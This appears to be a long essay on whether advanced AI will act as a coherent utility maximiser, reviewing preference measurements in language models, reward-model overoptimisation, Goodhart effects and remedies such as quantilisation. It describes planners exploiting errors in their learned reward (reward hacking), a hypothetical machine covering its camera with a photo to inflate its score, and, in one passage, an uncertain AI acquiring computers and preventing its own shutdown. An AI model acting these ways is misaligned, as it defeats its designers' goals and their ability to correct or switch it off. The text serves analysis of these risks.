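Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of lotteries, and therefore every pair of outcomes, though it may rank two equally. A paperclip maximiser with complete preferences already ranks a galaxy of wire loops a thousand atoms long against a planet of ordinary paperclips. Millidge's utility oracle is supposed to provide such rankings. The theorem can represent them as numbers, but it can't show that the agent has them, because completeness is one of its assumptions.

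One reply is that any machine that has to act has complete preferences. It will always do one thing or another, and we can treat whatever it picks as its preference, or as indifference if it picks at random. Thornley answers that there are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one of them will make you prefer it. But if you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may not prefer either, and you may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

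Defenders can try to show that a gap can cost you money. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album in exchange for both. You don't prefer what you have to the album, so you might accept. Then they offer you the egg alone for the album. You don't prefer the album to the egg either, so you might accept again, and you would have lost a dollar for nothing.

Thornley points out that your preferences never forced you to accept both trades. You can avoid the loss, he proposes, with a policy of never choosing anything you like strictly less than something you have already turned down. Since you turned down the egg with the dollar, the policy rules out choosing the egg without it, so you keep the album. You don't prefer the plain egg to the album, so the policy doesn't require you to act against your preferences.

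He argues that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A to choose later between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw being left with only worse options would have kept A.

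The policy does fill gaps in the agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar for the album, you behave as if you preferred the album to the plain egg. But this depends on which offers you have received, and a copy of you that had the album from the start, and never turned down the egg with the dollar, could accept the plain egg. Two copies of the same AI might likewise make opposite choices because they received offers in a different order. Neither would have lost anything by its own standards, but it would be odd to say that both were following a single well-defined goal that already covered the case.

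An agent with gaps in its preferences isn't necessarily safe. It might have no preference between two kinds of paperclip and still prefer a galaxy full of either to one with people in it. Gaps weaken premise 3 only if they are common among the futures the AI's planner chooses between.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales reaches a similar verdict on the simple form of the argument. He concludes that even if an advanced AI avoids exploitation, we can't infer that it will act as if it were maximising expected utility, though he thinks that seeing where the argument fails helps us to model such systems.

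### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if an AI satisfied all four axioms, the theorem would describe only its choices, not the scoring component that Millidge has in mind. As the commenter who defended Wald's theorem notes, an agent can act *as if* it worked out probabilities and then picked the option with the highest expected value, even when it has no separate parts for these two steps.

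A defender of premise 3 can accept this. An AI that acts as if it were maximising paperclips in every situation will be dangerous whether or not any part of it calculates a paperclip score. But we would need a reason to expect it to keep acting that way in situations unlike its training. A scoring component that covered those situations would be one. Without such a component, the defender has to rely on the coherence argument.

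In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument proves too little, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot whose motors follow a random number generator can be given a utility function over whole histories, where U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the robot takes after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over a thousand steps the robot scores 1,000, the maximum, and any other behaviour would have scored less. The robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, but nobody would expect it to seize power. Even the warehouse program is a utility maximiser if its utility function gives a point for each dollar it hands to the broker.

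Shah argues that coherence alone doesn't imply that an AI will have goals or be dangerous. He does not deny that people may build AIs with goals, or that such AIs may be dangerous. An AI that only twitches and an AI that carries out a plan to fill the galaxy with paperclips can both maximise a utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't tell us which behaviour to expect.

Shah's critics mostly accept the construction but deny that it settles much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but replies that any system worth modelling as a utility maximiser will look goal-directed. The random robot's utility function just lists everything the robot does, so it doesn't help predict the robot's behaviour, whereas "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts many of a chess program's moves. Grace (2021)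 also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can discourage behaviour even when they permit it, so they may put some pressure on an agent without guaranteeing where it ends up.

In his reply to Shah, Yudkowsky explains where such pressure might come from. Developers usually train AIs by grading the outcomes of what they do, and a strategy that trades in circles gets worse grades. An AI could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. He thinks natural selection did something similar to animals, which in everyday life mostly behave as if their desires were ranked.

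This argument is better than the theorem alone, but it relies on training rather than rationality. It assumes that developers will keep rewarding AIs for long-term results, which is plausible, since they want AIs that can finish long tasks. It also supports consistency only in the kinds of situations that the training graded. Training might remove the warehouse program's circular preferences about warehouses but not its circular preferences about launch sites, if it never had to choose a launch site. Premise 3 requires consistency in situations that the training did not cover.

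An AI that has learned to avoid waste in thousands of kinds of task may well have learned to avoid it in general, as a defender could argue. It might detect that it was repeating a cycle and stop, as a person would. But it could break the cycle by ranking A first, or B, or C, and avoiding the pump gives it no reason to choose one of these over another.

### The cost of consistency

Millidge's own objection is that coherence arguments leave out how much computation an agent would need. The number of situations it might need to evaluate grows almost exponentially as its world becomes more complex. A world described by 300 yes-or-no features, for example, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could store a separate score for each, so any usable function has to work out scores from a much smaller set of numbers. Because its makers can check only a tiny fraction of the states,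 the function has to extrapolate to the rest.

Millidge concludes that making an agent's utility function coherent often takes too much computation. But consistency can take very little. A function with one weight for each of the 300 features can score all 2 × 10⁹⁰ states by adding the weights of the features present in each state. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, and scoring a state takes at most 300 additions.

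The function takes many resources to build when it has to represent a complicated goal. Suppose a feature's value depends on other features, as an umbrella's value depends on whether it is raining. With 300 features, an extra weight for every pair would add 44,850 numbers, and one for every group of three would add another 4,455,100. The designers would need examples to set all of these, and a wrong weight would still produce a consistent ranking, but not the one they wanted. So Millidge's point about resources applies strongly to matching a target and much less to extending a goal.

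It has more force if the AI doesn't receive the world as a list of features. A real system might describe the same future in many ways, and a learned function could give each description a different score. To score that future consistently, the agent would have to recognise that the descriptions were equivalent, which can take a lot of computation.

Millidge also thinks that agents are harder to exploit than coherence arguments suggest. He compares exploitation to logic, where a single contradiction among someone's beliefs is enough to prove almost anything. People have contradictory beliefs, but others rarely exploit them this way because the right chain of reasoning is hard to find. Similarly, a profitable series of trades gets harder to find as an agent's preferences become more complicated. The agent can also refuse to deal with anyone it keeps losing to, which the warehouse program could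 do without changing its preferences.

That defence works against brokers, but it would not help an agent that wasted its own resources, say by tearing down a half-finished factory each time its evaluation of the site changed. In a world with many advanced AIs, would-be exploiters would also have more computing power.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* allows that such pressures may grow with ability. It separates the hypothesis that the first AGI will behave as if it had a utility function from the hypothesis that AIs will do so more and more as they go far beyond human level. It suggests that the first AGIs might be like people, who are fairly goal-directed but only partly fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. On this view, an AI could become coherent during a FOOM even if it wasn't coherent at the start, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's 2008 account requires.

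### Preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

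They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities, using a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. The predicted chance that an AI chooses x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, this chance is about 84 percent.

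The fit was better for larger language models. The researchers took random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle like the warehouse program's. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, but for the largest models the rate was below 1 percent. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, which the researchers treat as a sign of growing completeness.

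Other results were closer to expected utility theory itself. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries over outcomes, larger models assigned each lottery a utility closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

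The researchers also tested whether models valued some situations as a means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two endings with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting points came closer to what they would be if their value derived from the endings. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

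These findings count against the idea that language models just give unrelated opinions. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity it produced in the model. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. A simple formula can therefore extract information about preferences from inside these models, though this alone doesn't show that the models use that information to choose actions.

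The evidence on actions is weaker. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option its utility function ranked highest. The largest models did so more than 60 percent of the time. The two kinds of answer are clearly connected, but the utility function would have mispredicted many of the choices.

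Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the connection more directly. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven newer models, asking about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. This was sometimes an outcome the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

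If the rankings motivated the models, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they preferred. But a panel of three other language models, which were not shown which outcome went with which text, chose the high-utility text only 51.2 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

To check whether the models were already doing their best, or whether the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to work hard. The judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models' work did get worse when success would fund something harmful, and the judges chose it over work with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. This could reflect training against helping with harm, but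 a utility function of the kind premise 3 needs should also have made a difference among the other outcomes.

The result is evidence that a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked and not use that ranking to guide its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. The result does not rule out that some AI will act on its preferences. Writing a slightly better essay for an imaginary sponsor is a strange way to pursue a goal, and a system trained for long tasks might behave differently.

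A model's answers can also become inconsistent when the question changes form. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that ask a language model how much a person would pay for something, fit a utility function to the answers, and then act on it. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay $400 for one flight and $340 for another. It should also estimate that $60 in compensation would make her indifferent to swapping the first flight for the second. If it estimates $25 instead, no utility function of the kind these systems use can reproduce all three answers.

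Ford and colleagues found large and persistent inconsistencies of this sort across six language models, using examples about flights, apartments and hotels. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't contradict the finding that models have consistent preferences of their own. But a planner that asked a language model to score its options would be using this kind of judgement as its learned utility function, and the scores would depend on how the planner asked the question.

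The design of *Utility Engineering* would not reveal all such effects. For instance, if a model always answers "A", swapping the order of the options makes it look evenly divided between them. The fitted utilities would show a tie, although the model was responding to the position of the options. The paper's measure of decisiveness would fall in such a case, so its rise in larger models is reassuring on this point. That rise doesn't show whether the models would rank outcomes the same way if they were asked to price them instead of choosing between them.

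### Outcomes nobody asked about

Even if a model's answers about the 500 outcomes were perfectly consistent in every format, they would not determine its other preferences. A single ranking could account for its choices in all 124,750 pairs of outcomes, but infinitely many utility functions would fit that ranking and differ on everything else. The uniqueness clause doesn't rule these out, because it applies to an agent with preferences over all lotteries, including lotteries over outcomes the model was never asked about.

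Testing a fitted function on held-back choices only partly addresses this, because both outcomes in each pair already have scores based on other comparisons. A tennis ranking can similarly predict a match between two players who have never met, as long as both have played other people on the list, but it can't predict how someone who isn't on the list will do.

Quantities are an easier case because researchers can fit a curve. To compare the value that models put on different groups of people or animals, Mazeika and colleagues used the formula U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of individuals, and it often fitted very well. But if nobody had asked about numbers above a million, a function that followed the same curve up to a million and then stayed flat would fit the answers equally well. Only the original function would always give an AI some reason to want more.

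Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that models' preferences do extend in an orderly way. They trained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and report that the change carried over to new scenarios. Those scenarios were still written questions about recognisable subjects, whereas the argument for catastrophe concerns futures that might not fit any concept the model had during training.

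A language model will usually give an answer about those futures too, if someone describes them and insists on "A" or "B". Researchers could ask about galaxies of thousand-atom wire loops, describe the same galaxies in several ways, and count how often the model's preferences form cycles or change with the description. They wouldn't need to know which galaxy is better, because premise 3 requires only that the AI's verdicts be consistent with one another.

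## What happens when a planner searches against a learned utility function

Researchers who want to know how an AI ranks strange futures have to think of those futures and describe them, whereas a planner generates its own, often in enormous numbers, and acts on whichever scores highest. If the scores come from a learned utility function, its mistakes matter much more under this kind of selection than they would if futures came up at random.

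### Why errors collect at the top

Suppose the trainee examiner marks a thousand essays, and the one with the highest mark wins a prize. Her marks are fair on average, but she gives some essays a few points too many and others a few too few. Overmarked essays move up the list, so the winner is probably both a good essay and one she overmarked. If ten thousand essays compete, the winner will probably have benefited from a bigger mistake.

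A planner that picks the plan with the highest score from a learned utility function selects both for good plans and for errors that make plans score too high. The more plans it considers, the larger the errors it can find. This is why Millidge describes the planner as an adversary of the function, though picking the highest score requires no intention to cheat.

A good planner can also revise a plan repeatedly, keeping each change that raises the score, whether or not it makes the plan better. Millidge thinks it is often easier to get a high score by doing something weird, unlike the examples the function learned from, than by solving the problem.

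A utility oracle would remove only some of these errors, because the planner also exploits mistakes in its world model. If the workshop machine's model wrongly predicts that the office chairs will melt down into a million paperclips, the machine will favour melting them even if it counts paperclips perfectly. It can detect that error when the paperclips fail to appear, but no failed prediction would reveal an error in its utility function.

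### A worked example

Suppose each plan has an *intended worth*, which is how good the planner's designers would consider it, and a scoring error. The planner has access only to their sum. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best-scoring of 10 plans then scores about 2.2 on average, the best of 1,000 about 4.6, and the best of 1,000,000 about 6.9. Since worth and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average, so the chosen plans are worth about 1.1, 2.3 and 3.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the expected worth is the score multiplied by Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error)). If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 plans would score about 10 and be worth about 1.

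So the planner always gets a plan worth less than its score, but it still benefits from searching more. This changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance that the function overrates a plan by more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. It overrates one plan in a hundred by more than 10, and one in ten thousand by more than 100. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically around 1,200, and the next largest is typically hundreds lower. Since a plan's worth hardly ever exceeds 5, it has almost no effect on which plan scores highest.

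| Plans searched | Worth of the best plan available | Worth of the chosen plan, normal errors | Worth of the chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

If the errors in the learned utility function are heavy-tailed, a planner that searches a million plans does hardly better than one that picks a plan at random, and much worse than one that searches ten.

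Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider all plans that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise without limit, assuming that the errors are independent of worth. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than worth does, the average worth of these plans falls back to that of a random plan. If the errors have a light enough tail and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the average rises without limit.

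"Catastrophic Goodhart" also tests whether real reward models have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model, which suggests light-tailed errors. A search for strings of text with extreme scores found a highest score of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. The search couldn't cover every possible string, so some much higher scores may exist.

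Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of a plan's true worth, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice. Suppose the learned function makes errors only on mediocre plans. As the planner searches more, nearly all the top scores will come from mediocre plans that are scored too high, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

### Are slightly wrong values disastrous?

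These effects are forms of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of such effects. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the example with normal errors. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the score and the worth are no longer related as they were in the training examples. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model might learn to prefer length, and optimisation would then produce answers far too long to be useful.

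The other two kinds are causal and adversarial. In the causal kind, the score depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it, such as length if informative answers happen to be long. In the adversarial kind, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. Millidge's planner is an adversary only in a looser sense, since regressional and extremal effects don't require deliberate manipulation.

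The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether there is a formal argument that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to disaster. The closest he has seen is the literature on extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions might agree closely about familiar outcomes, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, in which they may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, we should expect the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function to have about as much true value as a random arrangement of matter.

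Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight and needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also points out that it puts no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still lead to disaster. Taken at face value, it implies that if two people had slightly different ideas of pleasure, either one's control of the future would be disastrous for the other.

Kwa and colleagues supply part of the missing account. In their setting, whether the search goes badly depends on the tail of the error distribution. But their result concerns errors that are independent of how good an outcome is, and slightly wrong values might be wrong in more systematic ways. Error alone is also not enough to cause a disaster. Researchers call a proxy *hackable* if it ever ranks the worse of two policies higher, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this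 does not determine whether the policy an agent ends up with will be harmful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more ambitious formal argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two agents. One acts without any information about the world or its designers' preferences, like a robot running an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over. The other knows the world very well but maximises an objective unrelated to what its designers want. They assume that the second agent does much more harm, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two agents' results.

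They then prove that a capable agent's objective can avoid catastrophe only if it contains at least D/p bits of information about the designers' preferences. p is the best chance a capable agent would have of achieving any particular outcome it aimed for, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of optimising an unrelated objective. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated objective achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of that information, or about 290 megabytes.

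That would be feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones were unattainable. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of the others. An extension relaxes this by letting outcomes in the same group share a value. But people train utility functions because they expect examples to help predict the value of new cases, so the argument depends on how far they do.

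### Gao's gold reward model

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

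The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the planner does in the worked example. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it tends to write higher-scoring answers. They measured how far each method moved the model from its original behaviour using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new behaviour and the old. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

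In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, α reflects the early gains, and β determines how quickly they wear off. The first formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the starting score at twice that distance. The researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

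Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the language model larger did not worsen overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to regressional effects and β mostly to extremal ones, because independent normal errors could not have made the gold score fall.

If the formulas held at any distance, the loss would eventually grow without limit, but the researchers warn against extrapolating. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the experiment could not detect cases where the gold model itself differs from what people want.

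### What later studies added

An agent without a separate scoring component can still overoptimise. Some training methods adjust a language model directly on human preferences, without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

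*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either always rises, always falls, or changes direction once as n increases.

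The theorem allows all four patterns, although their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable" and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeats this claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so more search never does harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) carried out the most direct update of Gao's experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score best-of-n could achieve. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M). For their smallest proxy model, log M fitted almost as well, but both fitted far better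 than M or √M.

They explain the slow growth with a simple theory. It assumes that each answer's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the training data consist of M comparisons between answers. Using these comparisons to choose answers then raises average quality by at most σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence from the original behaviour and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited because the comparisons give no information about answers outside them, so the expected quality of those answers is just the average.

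In this model, returns to data diminish very quickly. If M is large and p is fixed, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original behaviour cannot raise the limit on the gain.

This supports Millidge's view that the quality of an AI's utility model limits how much useful optimisation the AI can do. But quality here is measured by the gold model, so the limit is on how well the AI can match a target. It does not limit how effectively an AI could pursue the plans its own utility function scores highest, whether we would call the resulting behaviour incoherent or just strange.

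### Three remedies

Millidge lists several ways to make a planner less likely to exploit errors in its learned utility function. The first is for the AI to learn how uncertain the function's scores are.

In the worked example with normal errors, a planner given the distributions would halve every score. It would choose the same plan but correctly estimate its expected worth as 3.4 instead of 6.9. Aouad and colleagues use a more general version of this result, in which if each option's score equals its expected true reward given the data, the average score of the chosen options equals their average true reward, however hard the planner searches.

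Accounting for uncertainty in the scores is more useful when the errors are heavy-tailed, because a score in the thousands is then almost certainly a mistake. A planner that accounted for this would ignore such scores and choose a plan that scored about 3.5, which would be worth about 1 on average, compared with 0.003 for the top-scoring plan out of a million.

A real AI would have to estimate its own errors, and it has the least evidence about them in the situations that differ most from its training. One method is to train several utility functions on the same examples and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. A pessimistic planner might then subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average. It would prefer a plan that scored 3 ± 0.5 to one that scored 6 ± 4, since 2.5 is more than 2. Earlier studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found that such methods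 can reduce overoptimisation. But if all the functions learned the same error from the examples, their scores will agree and the planner won't detect it.

The second remedy is *quantilisation*. The AI starts with a trusted source of plans, such as imitations of what a careful person would do, and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 percent instead of taking the top plan. This makes any given plan at most a hundred times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If the trusted source produced a disastrous plan once in a million times, the quantiliser would do so at most once in ten thousand, however wrong its scores were.

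The protection weakens if the AI quantilises repeatedly, because the factor of a hundred can apply at each step, which could make it a million after three steps. Quantilising also doesn't ensure good plans. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the top 1 percent of plans are worth only about 0.2 on average. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies to a quantiliser too, since it in effect picks at random from the plans above a threshold. As the top fraction shrank, its plans would become no better than average.

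The third remedy is to penalise the AI for departing from a trusted policy. Developers of language models often do this by reducing the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It prevented some of the later decline but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

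Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. With the errors in the worked example, an AI could follow the trusted policy 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise pick a plan that scored above 10,000. This would raise its average score by about 20 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01, so the penalty would be tiny. But the AI's plans would be worth no more on average than the trusted policy's.

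Limited optimisation can still be better than none. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with even very little information about its designers' preferences can do better than one with none, provided a penalty keeps its policy close enough to the uninformed one. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but doesn't give developers a way to find them. Khalaf and colleagues give a procedure for finding the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, but it needs examples with true scores, which would be hard to get for the situations a rapidly improving AI might reach.

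### Would an uncertain AI be indifferent?

Millidge goes further in a footnote, suggesting that a correctly calibrated AI very far from its training data would be so uncertain about its scores that it would have almost no preference between actions. He thinks this would almost certainly be safe.

Some of the theory supports him. In Aouad and colleagues' model, all answers that appear in no comparison have the same expected value, so an AI choosing between them would have no reason to prefer one. Marklund and colleagues argue that random behaviour is usually harmless in the settings they consider, because serious damage requires competence. For example, a coding agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

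Their comparison also shows that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on calibration. An untrained neural network used as a utility function contains no information about what people want, but it still gives every outcome a definite score. A capable agent that trusted those scores would work hard to reach whatever outcome happened to score highest. If it recognised that the scores were meaningless, it would have no reason to prefer that outcome to any other.

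Even a well-calibrated AI may not be indifferent between familiar and unfamiliar options. If every unfamiliar option has an expected value of 0 and the AI knows that its present situation is worth −2, it will prefer to try something unfamiliar. It will avoid unfamiliar options only if it expects familiar ones to be better, or if its designers make it averse to uncertainty.

Second, an AI that is uncertain which outcomes are good has a reason to find out. Suppose that two unfamiliar plans are each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, independently of each other. Both have an expected value of 0, so the AI is indifferent between them. But suppose it can investigate first, which reduces its total value by 0.1, and then carry out the better plan. At least one plan is good with probability 0.75, so even if the AI has to carry out one of them, its expected value is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. The AI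 will therefore prefer to investigate, and to keep both plans available in the meantime. It might do this by asking its designers, but it might also acquire more computers and make sure that nobody switches it off.

Third, whether random choice is safe depends on what the AI is choosing between. A robot that sends random signals to its motors will probably fall over. An AI that picks at random from a list of competent plans, some of which involve shutting down a power grid, could do great harm.

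Calibration may also fail under search. An AI's estimate of its uncertainty is another learned function, with its own errors. If the planner favours plans with high scores and low estimated uncertainty, it will tend to find plans whose scores are too high and whose uncertainty is underestimated. An AI might be well calibrated about a thousand random unfamiliar plans and still be badly overconfident about the one its planner selects.

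## Whether a broken utility function gives incoherence or a strange goal

A planner that finds a plan with far too high a score will try to carry it out. Millidge and an early commenter on his post disagree about how the AI would then behave. Millidge thinks it would be acting on noise in its learned utility function, so its actions would be incoherent and would not serve "some coherent alien utility". He concludes that the quality of an AI's utility function limits how much optimising power it can use.

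The commenter calls this unfounded optimism. The commenter argues that the best decisions under *any* utility function are coherent, so an agent of Millidge's schematic design would keep functioning after its utility function broke, but would work towards some bizarre goal. If so, the argument for catastrophe works with a broken learned function and doesn't need an oracle. But if Millidge is right, premise 3 fails in the situations the argument is about.

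### Paperclips in the picture

The commenter offers an existence proof, which the paperclip workshop can illustrate. Suppose the machine learned its utility function from camera images that people had labelled with the number of paperclips in the room. In every example, the number of clips in the image matched the number in the room, so a function that counted either would fit. If the machine learned to count clips in the image, it could get a top score by taping a photograph of a full warehouse over its lens.

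The commenter describes this kind of break as the utility function collapsing from things in the world onto the sensor inputs that normally track them. At least in theory, AIXI with a suitable reward is a consistent and stable agent that maximises such a function. The workshop machine would have a clear long-term project of keeping the photograph in place, the camera working and the power on.

This refutes the claim that a broken utility function *must* make an agent incoherent, but it doesn't show what usually happens. A count of clips in an image is unusually easy to apply consistently. A function that broke less tidily might give an enormous score to one pattern of shadows on the workshop floor, which would disappear within hours as the light changed. The commenter accepts that an agent might really "start flipping out" if its utility function had enough sudden jumps. AIXI also has unlimited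 computing power and always finds its best option, whereas a real planner considers only a sample of plans and may consider different ones each time.

### Four meanings of "incoherent"

Part of the disagreement is about what "incoherent" means. It can mean that no utility function fits the agent's choices. The commenter is clearly right in this sense, because if the machine always picks the plan that scores highest on one fixed function, then that function fits its choices, however badly it has broken. Even if someone replaced every score with a random number, the new function would fit the new choices. But this doesn't tell us much, since Rohin Shah's random robot also maximises a utility function.

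A second possibility is that the agent's goal changes with the time of day or with trivial details of its situation. Millidge's case is much stronger here. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of a million plans scored about 6.9, and about half of that was error. Suppose the errors depend on the light in the workshop, so every plan gets a new error each morning while the rest of its score stays the same. Yesterday's winning plan will score only about 3.4 today, and some other plan will score about 6.9. Unless a day's work has raised the old plan's score by about 3.5 points, the machine will switch to the new plan, so it will abandon most of the factories it starts.

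Suppose instead that the errors depend on outcomes. For example, the machine overrates loops of wire a thousand atoms long, whatever the lighting. The plan that scored highest yesterday will then score highest again today, and may keep doing so for years, as the commenter predicts. So the two sides disagree, in effect, about what the errors depend on. A learned function could easily have errors of both kinds, and neither Millidge nor the commenter gives evidence about which kind a planner would find more often.

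People also call an agent incoherent when it achieves very little. The machine with the photograph has achieved nothing that its designers wanted, but it has done as well as possible by its own utility function. Millidge's limit on optimising power applies to the designers' measure, but not obviously to the machine's own, because whether a plan works depends mainly on the machine's world model. A machine that overrates loops of wire may still be excellent at making them. To lose much of its power, it would also have to keep changing its goal.

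Finally, an AI may produce different outcomes when it attempts the same task several times. This can happen without any of the other problems. A good poker player, for instance, bluffs at random. Similarly, a hundred copies of an AI could sample different plans, so that each settles on a different bizarre goal and pursues it steadily for decades. Comparing the copies would show only variation, even though each would be the agent the commenter describes.

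### Errors without a standard

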